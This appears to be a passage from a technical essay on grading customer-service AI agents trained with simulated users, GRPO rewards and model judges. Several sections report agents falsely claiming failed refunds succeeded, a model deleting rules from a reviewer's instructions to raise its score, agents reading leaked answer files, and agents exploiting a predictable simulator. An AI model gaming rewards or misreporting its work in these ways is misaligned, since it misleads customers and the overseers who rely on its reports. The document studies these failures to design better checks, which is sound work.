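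GPT-5 succeeded in 32.1% of its attempts at the seven tasks and 64.5% of its attempts at the rest. The gap was only about 5 points for each of the other two models. If the seven tasks were simply harder, the strongest model would probably not have had the largest gap. Cao's explanation is that the score depends on whether a model happens to share the author's reading of the policy. The exact differences are uncertain because each model made only 28 attempts at these tasks.

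*τ³-Bench* revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven, but left the ambiguous policy text in place. One clause lets customers with basic economy tickets upgrade their cabin, and another forbids changes to basic economy flights. In one revised task, the agent should upgrade the ticket and then change the flight, but in another it should refuse to do so. Each customer's instructions now point to the intended answer, but Cao argues that one more sentence in the policy would have settled both tasks and any future ones.

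None of the 114 retail tasks had this problem. The retail policy also has gaps, but the retail tools reject the actions that would make those gaps matter. Enforcing a rule in the tool therefore helps with grading as well as safety, as long as the rule is simple enough to program.

Reference outcomes can also be too lenient. In an audit of 1,368 retail conversations, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found agents that changed an address without asking the customer to confirm, or made changes in an order the policy forbids, and still earned full reward. The final database was correct, and *τ²-Bench* did not check how the agents reached that state. The audit mentions only a few such cases, but Im cites a study of the airline tasks in which 8% to 17% of the calls that changed data broke a rule even though the final database was correct.

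An error in the reference outcome is particularly harmful in training because it affects every attempt at the task. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports a case in which one language model reviewed contracts and another repeatedly rewrote the reviewer's instructions to raise its score. A faulty import program had labelled a contract without mandatory tax clauses as compliant. The reviewer lost points for correctly flagging the missing clauses, so the second model deleted the tax rules from the instructions, which raised the score but made the reviewer worse.

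### Leaked answers and flattering test sets

The agent must also have no access to the judge's information. In Wahi's early tests, agents could open files from previous runs, some of which contained the expected answers, and they scored 100% on 47 contract cases. Without access to the files, agents given the same instructions scored 68.1%. The judge made no error, because the answers did match the reference.

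Wahi discovered the leak through a badly written test case. Its expected answer called a full stop in a standard opening paragraph a serious violation. No honest reviewer would conclude that, so an agent that passed the case must have seen the answer. Wahi now plants one impossible case in each test set and treats a perfect score as a reason to investigate. For customer service, a developer could include a refund task whose expected amount has no basis in the order or the policy, and leave that task out of the training reward.

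A judge's measured accuracy can be misleading too. Wahi adjusted the instructions of a judge that rates software from 1 to 5 until its scores exactly matched those of senior engineers on 12 of 15 code directories (80%). On a larger set of 54, it matched 51.9%. If the larger set includes the original 15, the judge matched only about 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

Some of that drop may come from labeling errors, because the engineers scored only the first 15 directories and a model tuned to imitate them scored the rest, with some mistakes. Even without any tuning, 12 matches out of 15 would be compatible with a true rate from about 55% to 93%. A developer needs a larger set of human labels that nobody used to adjust the judge.

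Better instructions did not solve the problem. Wahi rewrote the scoring criteria four times, and agreement on the 54 directories fell from 46.3% to 42.6%. It then rose to 51.9% when the judge had to write its reasons before its score. In one case, the judge detected that a program silently discarded its errors but praised this as defensive coding. More information would not have changed that verdict, because the judge had already detected the defect and misclassified it as a strength.

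### One false pass among eight attempts

GRPO compares attempts with each other, so a rare grading error can have a large effect. If all eight attempts at a task fail but the judge passes one, the mean reward is 1 / 8 = 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.331. The false pass gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ +2.65 and each of the other attempts gets −0.38, the same values as when a simulator rewards only the false refund claim. In a group with four genuine successes, each success gets only +1, less than half the advantage of the false pass.

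Dividing by the standard deviation causes part of this. Sutawika and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits this division. The advantages would then be +0.875 and −0.125, so the update would be smaller but would still make the failed attempt more likely.

Such groups need not be rare. If a judge passes 2% of failures, the chance of at least one false pass in eight failed attempts is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%. What matters most is how often the agent really succeeds. If it succeeds with probability s, the judge passes a failure with probability f, and every real success passes, then the share of passes that are false is

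(1 − s) × f / (s + (1 − s) × f).

| Real success rate | False passes as a share of all passes, with f = 2% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 1% | 66% |

On the hardest tasks, a judge that is right 98% of the time could still give most of its rewards to failed attempts. These are also the tasks from which a developer most wants the agent to learn something new.

Consistent false passes are more dangerous than random ones because they reward the same behaviour repeatedly. Random false passes would mostly add noise, since training would favour a different kind of failure each time. An agent's own account of its work can sway a judge's verdict, and the judge in Im's study was lenient and highly consistent. A reference outcome that wrongly requires a certificate also rewards the same mistake repeatedly, because the one attempt in eight that issues the certificate gets an advantage of +2.65.

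### Grading claims against the log

The safest approach is to break the judge's task into specific comparisons between the agent's claims and the log. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) does part of this on *τ-bench* by checking what the agent did separately from what it said about the policy.

For the failed refund, a model would extract the claim that the agent refunded the customer's card and would have to name the log entry that supports it. A program would then check that the entry records a successful refund of the right order and amount. The only refund call returned an error, so the claim would fail however convincing the agent's message was. Kumar and colleagues found some support for this kind of design. When they numbered the sentences of a source and required the judge to cite one for each error, false alarms fell by about 14% and the judge found almost as many errors. With only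 the three source sentences closest to each claim, the judge found 98% of the errors it found with the full text, although false alarms rose slightly.

For every failed call that affects the customer's request, the judge should also look for a message that discloses the failure. This would catch the agent that talks a customer out of a trip without disclosing that the flight search failed. It would not catch the forgotten t-shirt order if the agent said nothing false about it, so when a task has only one reference outcome, a program still has to compare the final database with that outcome.

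Wahi recommends that a failed mechanical check overrule the model's approval. This seems right when a refund does not appear in the data. It is riskier when the result differs from a reference outcome, because many reference outcomes have turned out to be wrong. A person should review tasks on which capable agents nearly always fail.

A developer should also measure false passes directly instead of relying on overall agreement. Even if the judge passes none of 100 failed conversations, its false-pass rate could still be about 3%. If the agent's real success rate were 1%, three quarters of the passes would then be false. It is more efficient to read the conversations the judge passed, starting with tasks that the agent almost never passes.

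## Whether the hidden goal captures what users value

Even a judge that never misreads the log grades the agent against a goal that a developer wrote before the conversation. Suppose the goal is to book a customer the cheapest flight to Chicago on Friday. The agent books it and earns a reward of 1. But the flight has a nine-hour overnight layover, and the agent took twenty messages and asked for the customer's name three times. A real customer would mind the layover and the tedious conversation, but the written goal covers neither, so better access to the log would not change the grade.

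This omission also affects training. If all eight attempts in a GRPO group book the right flight, the agent doesn't learn to prefer the quick attempts to the tedious ones. Training will also favour pestering customers for extra confirmations if that makes success slightly more likely.

### People in place of the simulator

The main evidence for this objection comes from Zhou and colleagues, who replaced the simulator with 451 people from the crowd-work site Prolific. Participants read the customer's instructions for one of 165 *τ-bench* tasks, talked to the agent (GPT-5.2) and ended the conversation when they thought it was finished. Three separate groups each covered every task, giving 495 conversations. Then 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent.

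After each conversation, participants reported in a survey whether the agent had completed the task. The five answers ranged from failure through partial success to exceeding expectations, with a separate one for requests that policy ruled out. Six more questions covered efficiency, the number of clarifying questions, how much effort they took to answer, how human the agent seemed, how smoothly the conversation went and whether the participant would use the agent again. Participants also gave an overall score from 1 to 5.

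The simulated customers were much easier to serve. The table compares GPT-4o with the human participants.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switch to another request or approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one airline task, the agent pulled up the wrong reservation. The human customer wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, apologised and asked the agent to add three bags to that reservation instead. The agent's success rate was 63.6% with people and higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

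### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combine these comparisons into a score from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + (1 − ECE) × 100 + Eval) / 6.

D1 to D4 cover style, how the customer gives information, clarification, and reactions to errors. Each is an average of Dice coefficients, which compare a simulator's rate M of some behavior with the human rate H:

Dice = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H).

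For GPT-4o's politeness this is 2 × 15.3 / (15.3 + 49.0), or about 48 out of 100.

The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how much the agent's success rate differs between simulated and real customers. It is the average gap across groups of tasks of similar difficulty, weighted by the number of tasks in each group. If the gap is 10 points on the easier half of the tasks and 20 points on the harder half, ECE is 0.15. Eval measures how closely the model's survey answers match people's. It is 100 × (1 − MAE), where MAE is the mean absolute difference between their answers, with all answers converted to a 0–1 scale.

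DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index among the simulators, at 76.0, while the human groups scored 92.9 when compared with one another. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration, its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty in 13% of its messages, compared with 6% for people on the same 50 tasks.

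The index is a poor guide for choosing a self-judging simulator because only one of its six parts concerns ratings. Claude 3 Haiku, an old, small model, had the best Eval score (78.3) but an index of only 57.6. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 74.3 on Eval. Humans scored 97.4, which would be a remarkably close match for ratings of single conversations on such coarse scales. The Eval score may compare group averages instead, in which case the gap between models and people is smaller than it looks.

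### Ratings that are too generous

Zhou and colleagues examined the ratings of GPT-5.1, whose Eval score was close to average. The model overestimated how human the agent seemed by 1.11 points on a three-option question, or 55% of the scale. It overestimated willingness to use the agent again by 0.83 points out of a possible 4, and the overall score by 18% of the scale. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

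According to the paper, GPT-5.1 and the person rated the same conversation. GPT-5.1 was therefore rating a conversation it had read but not taken part in, so the result counts against a satisfaction judge that sees only the transcript at least as directly as it counts against a simulator that judges its own conversations.

Adding 0.7 points to every rating would not harm training, because GRPO subtracts the group mean. Inflation is a problem if almost every conversation gets a high rating, which leaves little to learn from, or if the model inflates ratings more for some kinds of behavior than for others. An average error cannot distinguish these cases from harmless inflation.

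### A reward that barely tracks success

The privileged check did not match people's views either. Human ratings were distributed almost identically for conversations with a database reward of 1 and those with a reward of 0, on every quality in the survey. Even participants' judgments of success often differed from the reward. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those with a reward of 1.

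If both figures use the same definition of success, people were no more likely to report success when the reward was 1 (at most 67%) than when it was 0. If the 63.6% success rate covers all 495 conversations, about 315 had a reward of 1 and 180 had a reward of 0. People would then have reported success in roughly 127 of the 180 conversations with a reward of 0, and failure or partial success in roughly 104 of the 315 with a reward of 1. Some of those 104 may be correct refusals, because it is unclear from the published figures how Zhou and colleagues counted refusals.

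They summarise the relationship with Cramér's V, a measure of association between two sets of categories:

V = √(χ² / (n × (k − 1))).

Here χ² measures how far the counts depart from what unrelated categories would produce, n is the number of conversations, and k is the number of categories in the smaller set. V ranges from 0 for no association to 1 for the strongest possible. Comparing three human verdicts (yes, no and ruled out by policy) with two rewards gave V = 0.168. This association is weak but probably real, because it implies a χ² of about 14, which would occur by chance about once in a thousand times if the conversations were independent.

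Much of the mismatch between the reward and what users value may come from refusals. When people said that policy ruled out their request, the reward was 1 in 81% of cases, compared with 63.6% overall. An agent that correctly refuses a forbidden refund has done its job, so these cases count in the reward's favour, although Zhou and colleagues see a problem in rewarding conversations that leave the user worse off.

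### Which side is wrong

The reward does not track smoothness or efficiency, which is fine if it is only meant to measure completion. It would be a problem if a developer reported the reward as a measure of how well the agent serves people. The disagreements about success are more serious because both sides are meant to measure the same thing. Which side is wrong depends on what happened in each case.

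| Reward | Customer's verdict | What happened | What needs correcting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Success | The agent confirmed a refund that failed | The customer's impression |
| 0 | Success | The customer chose a different but permitted option, and the agent provided it | The reference outcome |
| 0 | Success | The agent granted a forbidden refund | The use of the customer's verdict as the grade, since the shop's interests count too |
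| 1 | Failure | The agent correctly refused and explained the policy | The use of the customer's verdict as the grade |
| 1 | Failure | No change was due, and the agent gave an invented excuse | The check, which ignores what the agent said |
| 1 | Failure | The result met the written goal but lacked something the customer cared about | The written goal |

Zhou and colleagues do not break down their disagreements this way. Faulty reference outcomes probably explain some of them, since Princeton's list of 24 defective airline tasks would cover 72 of the 495 conversations. But even if people had called all 72 successful and the reward had been 0 every time, about 55 of the 127 unrecognised successes would remain unexplained. Participants may not have followed their instructions, for instance by choosing another payment method, or they may have believed a false report.

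A comparison with Im's study suggests that the customer's position matters. In Im's study, two people who labelled conversations for correctness agreed with a program of this kind in about 82% of cases. The comparison is rough because the tasks came from a later version of the benchmark. Zhou and colleagues' participants also saw some of the agent's reasoning and tool use in the chat interface, which ordinary customers don't see, so real customers might be misled more often.

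The study is a weak test of whether the written goal leaves out what people value, because the participants were given that goal and asked to adopt it. None of them had a real trip to take or a faulty lamp to return. Their judgments of success show how well a database comparison matches a person's reading of the same instructions. Their views on tedious or unnatural conversations are better evidence for the objection, since those reactions didn't come from the instructions. Testing the rest of the objection would require customers with real requests of their own.

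### Wants that the task leaves out

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this, although its users are simulated. The researchers took 74 web tasks with existing automatic checks and had GPT-5.6-terra play 44 people, such as a retired person in no hurry or a manager with a deadline. The model rewrote each request in the words of the person it was playing and could add conditions. Nine agents attempted the tasks, and the simulated person rated the results.

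In one task, the agent had to send a job offer on a freelancing site. An older user asked it to confirm a fixed price before sending anything. The agent stopped before sending the offer, so it failed the check, but the user rated it 5 out of 5. The check was wrong because it was based on the original request, which the user had changed.

Requested stops accounted for 11.2% of the runs that lost points, so a fixed reference outcome penalised some good behavior. In most of the runs that lost points (59.9%), the agent tried to do what the user asked and got it wrong.

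Completing the whole task also did not guarantee satisfaction. Of 646 fully completed runs with these users, 62.7% received the top rating and 25.9% received 3 or less. When the simulated user had no added personality and made the original request unchanged, the figures were 84.1% and 9.5%. This difference fits the objection, but it depends on how one model simulates what such people would want.

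### Satisfied with the wrong result

The opposite failure is at least as well documented. Bodhwani and colleagues had three people rate 150 customer-service conversations without knowing whether the agent had succeeded. Of the conversations they rated as satisfying, 57.5% had failed the task. The failure rate in the whole sample was 57.3%, so satisfying conversations were no more likely than average to have succeeded. The panel's ratings would favour a randomly chosen success over a randomly chosen failure only 44% of the time. Among the transcripts from agents that the researchers had deliberately impaired, one that broke off in the middle of a task got the highest average rating, 4.6 out of 7.

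The panel members read transcripts and were not the customers themselves. But Bodhwani and colleagues found a similar problem in the SimulatorArena mathematics conversations, where people rated help they had received. Among conversations rated 8 or more out of 10, 38.7% were incorrect. People who need help with a problem often have trouble noticing a wrong answer.

A voice-assistant study, *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), appears to contradict this. It reports a correlation of 0.87 between the share of task steps completed and user satisfaction. However, the comparison seems to use each system's average, which can track success well even if single ratings do not. There were also exceptions among systems, such as one that completed more steps than another (64.1% versus 61.2%) but had lower average satisfaction (4.27 versus 4.43 out of 6).

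### Estimating satisfaction from outside

If satisfaction is a separate quantity, a judge other than the user may measure it badly. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) examined 5,000 rated conversations in which an assistant guided people through recipes and household projects. Outside annotators agreed well with each other (a correlation of 0.70) but poorly with the users (0.24). Agreement among judges, even human ones, is therefore weak evidence that they know how the user felt.

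*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether knowing the particular user helps a judge estimate that user's satisfaction. In the study, 115 Chinese speakers planned meals, gifts, trips and courses of study with an assistant, then rated each of its replies from 1 to 5. The methods were tested on 6,474 replies to 90 of these users. All the judges in the table used the same small model, Qwen3-8B.

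| Method | Correlation with the user's ratings | F1 for dissatisfied turns |
|---|---|---|
| Judges without information about the user | 0.13 to 0.21 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Copying the user's rating of a similar earlier reply | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Judge with a memory of the user's past ratings | 0.36 | 0.37 |

F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of flagged turns that were dissatisfying and recall is the share of dissatisfying turns that the method flagged. In the full collection, users rated about 16% of replies 3 or lower. A judge that flagged every reply would therefore have an F1 of about 0.27, which is as good as or better than most of the judges without information about the user.

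To build the memory, a model reads the user's conversations about other kinds of task and works out what separated a rating of 3 from a 4 and a 4 from a 5. The judge then rates the new replies, and a final step adjusts its scores to the user's rating habits. If the user gave a 5 to 60% of earlier replies, roughly the top 60% of the new ones get a 5.

Copying an old rating did almost as well on correlation as the full method, so much of the benefit seems to come from knowing how generously the user rates. The memory was more useful for finding replies that disappointed the user. A correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variation in ratings. On a subset of 20 users, a stronger judge model, GPT-5.4-mini, reached 0.42.

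This supports giving the judge more information, since past ratings are also unavailable to an ordinary reader of the transcript. But an invented customer has no past ratings, so any unstated preference in a fully simulated conversation comes from the developer's description or the model's guess about people of that kind. A self-judging simulator can add such preferences to the written goal, but real customers may not share them. Even simulators with latent evaluation states had correlations of only about 0.4 with people's ratings.

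### Keeping two scores

Defenders of a separate judge can accept most of the objection and still reject self-judging. They can score the outcome and the customer's experience separately and never substitute one for the other. The judge scores the outcome from the database, log and policy. The experience score comes from the user's side, preferably from real customers or from a model that the developer has checked against them. Refusing the forbidden refund would count as a correct outcome with a disappointed customer, and the failed refund as a bad outcome with a happy one.

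*PersonaCUABench* helps with the second case by having the simulated user rate the agent twice on tasks that change something on a website. The user gives one rating when the agent reports its work and another after seeing what changed. A customer who was told that a refund went through can then revise the rating after learning that it failed. The conversation is already over by then, so the disclosure can't affect it. The gap between the two ratings also shows how much of the user's satisfaction depended on a mistaken belief.

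Reinforcement learning eventually needs a single number, and a developer could combine the scores so that a pleasant conversation never compensates for a bad outcome:

r = o × (1 − w + w × e),

where o is 1 for a correct outcome and 0 otherwise, e is the experience score from 0 to 1, and w is its weight. With w = 0.1, every success earns at least 0.9 and every failure earns 0.

In GRPO this protection is weaker than it looks. If all eight attempts succeed, their rewards differ only through e, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels w:

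Aᵢ = (eᵢ − mean(e)) / std(e).

On easy tasks, the agent would therefore train on the experience score at full strength, including any bias toward flattery, however small the developer made w. Dr. GRPO omits the division and so preserves the weight. A more cautious developer could leave the experience score out of the reward and reject any newly trained agent that completes more tasks but gets lower ratings from real customers.

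## What the simulated user still controls

A privileged judge takes the grade away from the simulated user, but the simulator still writes half of every conversation the judge reads. It determines how clearly the customer explains the problem, which facts the agent has to ask for, whether the customer objects to a mistake and when the conversation ends. Training maximises the expected reward

J = Σ P(τ | π, u) · R(τ), summed over the possible conversations τ,

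where P(τ | π, u) is the probability that agent π and simulator u produce conversation τ, and R(τ) is the judge's grade. A better judge corrects R but leaves the simulator's contribution to P unchanged. An agent can therefore learn bad habits from conversations that the judge graded perfectly.

### Exact rewards from a predictable customer

Zeng and colleagues tested this with LOGIGEN. They trained a 32B Qwen model on part of their task collection, with DeepSeek-V3.2 simulating the customer. The reward came from the database, not the simulator. The two training runs differed only in the simulator's temperature, which controls how random a language model's output is.

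At temperature T, a model chooses each token with a probability proportional to p^(1/T), where p is the token's probability at temperature 1. If two possible next words have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1, the first has a probability of about 0.98 at temperature 0.1. A simulated customer at temperature 0.1 therefore gives almost the same replies each time the agent says the same things.

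The agent trained with the low-temperature customer received more reward, and received it sooner. Its scores on *τ²-Bench* also stayed high when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in the test. With GPT-4.1 as the customer, its retail score peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent trained at temperature 1.0 received less reward in training, but its scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved, and eventually passed the other agent's.

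Zeng and colleagues suggest that the first agent learned phrasings that drew hints or favourable replies from DeepSeek-V3.2. The scores don't show which habits it learned. The higher training reward is weak evidence of exploitation, because a predictable customer is also easier to serve. The later decline is stronger evidence, since easier practice alone would probably have made the agent's score level off rather than fall. Still, this is one experiment with two temperatures, and the decline was clearest in one domain.

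The experiment also suggests that some of the gain in LOGIGEN's main result might disappear with other simulated customers. The trained agent achieved its high success rate on *τ²-Bench* in conversations with DeepSeek-V3.2, which had also played the customer in training. The comparison with the untrained model is still fair, because both faced the same customer. The main training run used temperature 1.0, which should make any loss with other customers smaller.

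### Why variety helps where a better check cannot

An invented example shows why checking the outcome exactly doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the training simulator nearly always provides the customer's payment method without being asked. One agent asks for missing details. Its questions occasionally cause confusion, so it succeeds in 90% of conversations with any customer. Another agent waits for the customer to offer the details, and succeeds in 95% of conversations with the training simulator but 50% with other customers. Training favours the second agent even though the judge scores every conversation correctly.

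Now suppose a share m of the training conversations uses other customers. The second agent's average success rate becomes

0.95 × (1 − m) + 0.50 × m,

which is below 0.90 once m exceeds 1/9. Variety makes the shortcut fail during training, so the same exact reward now favours the better agent.

A higher temperature provides only some of this variety, because it varies what one model already tends to write. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-4o hardly ever wrote the very short messages that were common among people, so raising its temperature would be an inefficient way to prepare an agent for terse customers. Zeng and colleagues recommend using several different models as simulators, varying the personas and including customers who interrupt.

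### The same judges with different simulated users

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) varied the simulator much more and tested the trained assistants on people. They started every assistant from the same 3B model and trained it with GRPO in conversations of up to five user turns. Two other models graded each conversation from 0 to 10, and the reward was the average of their grades. These judges were separate from the simulated user, and they were privileged because they saw a summary of what the user wanted, which the assistant did not see.

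Suh and colleagues compared four simulators, all based on the same 14B model. The first role-played a user from a prompt. The second did the same but began with a real user's opening message. The third added a persona, such as an impatient user who expects short answers. For the fourth, they fine-tuned the model on what real users had written in WildChat.

They tested the assistants on WildBench with a different set of judges. They also had each assistant talk to simulators it had not trained with, including a second fine-tuned simulator built from separate WildChat data. The last two columns show the training judges' scores, converted to a 0–100 scale.

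| Simulator in training | WildBench requirements met | Score with the first role-playing simulator | Score with the second fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial assistant) | 51.1% | 68.5 | 61.1 |
| Role-playing | 53.6% | 88.5 | 73.0 |
| Role-playing, real opening message | 56.6% | 87.6 | 74.7 |
| Role-playing, personas | 57.7% | 87.6 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 61.5% | 88.7 | 82.8 |

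All four trained assistants scored within about a point of each other with the role-playing simulator, but the same judges scored them almost 10 points apart with the second fine-tuned simulator. The judges could evidently detect differences between the assistants once a user's behavior exposed them.

In the human study, 283 people worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Each person talked to two anonymous assistants side by side for at least five turns, choosing the better reply each time and continuing from it. The assistant trained with the first role-playing simulator won 50.6% of its comparisons with the initial assistant (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so people had no detectable preference for it. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% against the initial assistant and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-playing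 simulator, and both confidence intervals were entirely above 50%.

The role-play assistant's results also show that gains in tests with simulators may not carry over to people. It had gained 20 points with the simulator it trained on and 12 with one it had not trained on, but it had no measurable advantage with people. The tasks were different, which may explain some of this. The assistant may also have learned to behave in ways the two judges scored highly, and the judges stayed the same when the simulator changed. A developer who changes the test simulator should therefore change the judge as well.

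Using a larger model for the role-playing simulator did not help much. With personas, a newer 32B model produced an assistant that met 59.2% of the WildBench requirements, which was not significantly different from the result with the 14B version. Increasing the size of fine-tuned simulators from 7B to 32B raised the figure from 60.7% to 64.8%. This makes sense if a larger role-playing model mainly writes more fluently, while a larger fine-tuned one imitates real users more closely.

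These effects are larger than those in Naous and colleagues' experiment, where replacing a prompted simulator with a trained one gained only about one point under an external judge. Those conversations contained at most two simulated messages, so the simulator had fewer chances to distort them. Suh and colleagues' results support this explanation, since the advantage of training with their fine-tuned simulator grew during conversations with that simulator. However, they trained only one assistant per simulator, so their confidence intervals don't include variation between training runs.

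It is less clear how much the choice of simulator matters in customer service. On WildBench, the fine-tuned simulator's advantage over the first role-playing one was 12.9 points in creative writing but not significant in mathematics or coding, where answers are usually right or wrong. A refund is also either correct or not, but a customer-service agent has to obtain the facts itself, whereas a model tested on WildBench is given the earlier conversation and only has to write the next reply. LOGIGEN's retail decline suggests that the simulator still matters when a task has a definite right answer.

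### Leaving between "yes" and the refund

The simulator can also stop the agent by sending a stop signal. Even if a developer doesn't treat that signal as a verdict on success, the agent can't do anything after it.

For example, a customer may be entitled to a refund under a policy that requires the customer's confirmation first. The agent asks whether it should return $80 to the original card. The simulator writes "Yes, go ahead, thanks" and adds the stop signal, so the software ends the episode before the agent can call the refund tool. The judge correctly finds no refund in the database and gives a reward of 0, although the agent did what it should have done.

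An agent that issued the refund without asking would have received a reward of 1 from a check that compares only databases. Suppose four of eight attempts ask for confirmation and four don't, and the simulator ends the conversation too early in one of the four that ask. That attempt gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38. The average is −0.38 for the attempts that asked and +0.38 for those that didn't, so the early stop trains the agent to skip confirmation.

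In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, the researchers added a rule against such exits to the *τ²-Bench* simulator's instructions. Under this rule, authorising an action does not complete the task, and the customer may leave only after the agent has reported success, failure or a transfer to someone else. A message that authorises an action or asks a question must never contain the stop signal. If the agent promises to do something, the customer must wait until the agent confirms it is done.

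The rule seems clearly right, but its benefit is unknown. The researchers used it both with and without the enforcement system they were testing, so that early exits would add less noise to the comparison. The rule also relies on the simulator to follow instructions. A developer could add a safeguard in software by giving the agent one last turn to call tools after the stop signal, just as a real shop can issue a refund after the customer has closed the chat.

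### Letting the agent end the conversation

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) give the agent more control over when an episode ends. Their test environment, Thinkingbox, has 507 business tasks in areas such as hotel bookings and insurance claims. At each step, the agent can write to the user, call a tool or end the episode. Programs then check the final data for required and unwanted changes.

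If the agent decides when to stop, it can finish an authorised refund before ending the episode, so it is fair to blame the agent for ending too soon. Agents do sometimes end too soon. Li and colleagues classified an average of 7.0% of failed attempts as ones where the agent tried to act but left the user's request unresolved, for instance by omitting a required confirmation or giving a contradictory answer. The share ranged from 0.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 24.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

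The design has two weaknesses. In tasks where no data should change, an agent could pass a check of the data alone by ending the episode immediately. Li and colleagues also check the agent's final response, but in only 30 of the 507 tasks. Their simulated user is also deliberately cooperative and keeps the same objective throughout. If customers never leave on their own, an agent has no reason to learn that tedious questions can drive them away.

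### When a stop means "I accept"

The best behavior also depends on who can end the conversation. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that receive ambiguous questions. In one version, the assistant's answer ends the conversation. In the other, a simulated user either accepts the answer and ends the conversation, or corrects the answer.

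The REVOIR method asks a clarifying question only if the expected improvement in the answer outweighs the burden on the user. Suppose a question has two equally likely meanings, a correct final answer is worth 1, and each question or correction subtracts 0.1. If the first answer ends the conversation, guessing is worth 0.5 on average and asking is worth 0.9. If the user can correct a wrong guess, guessing is worth 0.95, because only half of the guesses need a correction. In tests with an 8B model, REVOIR was the only method that used fewer questions and corrections in total when the user could correct it.

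This depends on the simulator recognising wrong answers. If it accepts 20% of them, and a wrong final answer is worth nothing, guessing is worth only 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.86, and asking is once again the better choice. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that the simulator and human annotators made the same decision about whether to accept or correct an answer in 72 of 89 cases (81%). They consider this high, but one disagreement in five is a lot for a signal that ends the episode. The overall figure also doesn't distinguish accepting bad answers from rejecting good ones, which have opposite effects on the assistant.

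If the simulated user accepts a wrong answer, a correct outcome check would still give that answer a low score, so the simulator's mistake would not produce a false pass. But the assistant would miss a correction that a person might have offered. Relying on corrections is even riskier in customer service, because the agent may not be able to restore a cancelled booking.

### Briefs that give the task away

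A simulator can also make a task too easy by revealing its instructions. Suppose the brief for a headphone return lists the order number, the purchase date, the card that should receive the refund and the customer's willingness to accept store credit if the agent refuses. The simulator may put all of this in its first message. The agent doesn't need to find out anything, and it knows in advance that refusing will work. If it still reaches the correct database state, the judge passes it.

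Instructions to reveal information gradually help only if the simulator follows them. Suh and colleagues' role-playing prompt told the model not to be too detailed, but the users it simulated were still cooperative. The initial assistant scored 68.5 with the first role-playing simulator and 60.9 with the first fine-tuned one, which was more ambiguous and more likely to withhold information.

Another remedy is to give the simulator fewer details to recite. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task* proposes giving the simulator an abstract goal and the judge the full goal. In the headphones example, the simulator's instructions might include only that the customer wants their money back for a faulty product. The judge's instructions would specify that success requires a refund of $80 to the original card.

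This can go too far, because a simulator without the necessary facts tends to invent them. Thinkingbox avoids this by dividing the user's information in two. The opening request is fixed, and the simulator has a separate set of facts to reveal when the agent asks for them. The two ideas fit together well:

| Part of the task | Simulator | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract goal: money back for faulty headphones | Yes | Yes |
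| Facts: order number, purchase date, fault | Yes, to reveal when asked | Yes |
| Required result: $80 to the original card | No | Yes |

The judge should not require anything that the agent could not discover. If the full goal specifies a black replacement but the simulator has no colour preference, even a perfect agent can only guess. Every requirement should therefore follow from the customer's goal, the facts available on request or the shop's policy, which might say that refunds go to the original card.

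### Checking the simulator's conduct

A developer can't tell from an outcome check alone whether the agent or the simulated customer caused a failure. Thinkingbox restores the same data before every attempt, so differences between attempts at a task come from randomness in the agent, the simulator or both. Qwen3.8-27B passed 89.35% of tasks at least once in 20 attempts but only 10.93% all 20 times. Some of this gap, which Li and colleagues treat as a measure of the agent's reliability, could come from the simulated customer explaining itself better in some attempts than in others.

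A developer therefore needs to check separately whether the simulated customer kept to the goal, invented facts, revealed information too early or left with an action pending. This check can matter a lot, as *ARGUS* found rule-breaking behind many of the agent's successes.

Programs can detect some violations, such as a stop signal in the same message as an authorisation, or an order number that doesn't match the brief. Others require judgment. Li and colleagues had two language models check whether 19,390 simulated messages were grounded in the task and debate their verdicts. Two people then reviewed 120 of the messages. They confirmed most of the models' verdicts that a message was grounded, but far fewer of the verdicts that a message was ungrounded.

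A checker with that weakness is risky to use as an automatic filter. Suppose 5% of conversations are invalid, and the checker flags 80% of those along with 5% of the valid ones. It would flag 4% of all conversations correctly and 4.75% wrongly, so more than half of the discarded conversations would be valid.

### Whether to drop or score invalid episodes

If the simulator clearly caused the failure, scoring the episode as 0 penalizes the agent for something it could not control. In the confirmation example, dropping the interrupted attempt leaves seven successes with an advantage of zero, so the agent no longer learns to skip the confirmation. The same rule should apply to successes. If the simulator recited the whole brief, the episode gives little evidence of whether the agent can find out what a customer wants, even if the refund is correct.

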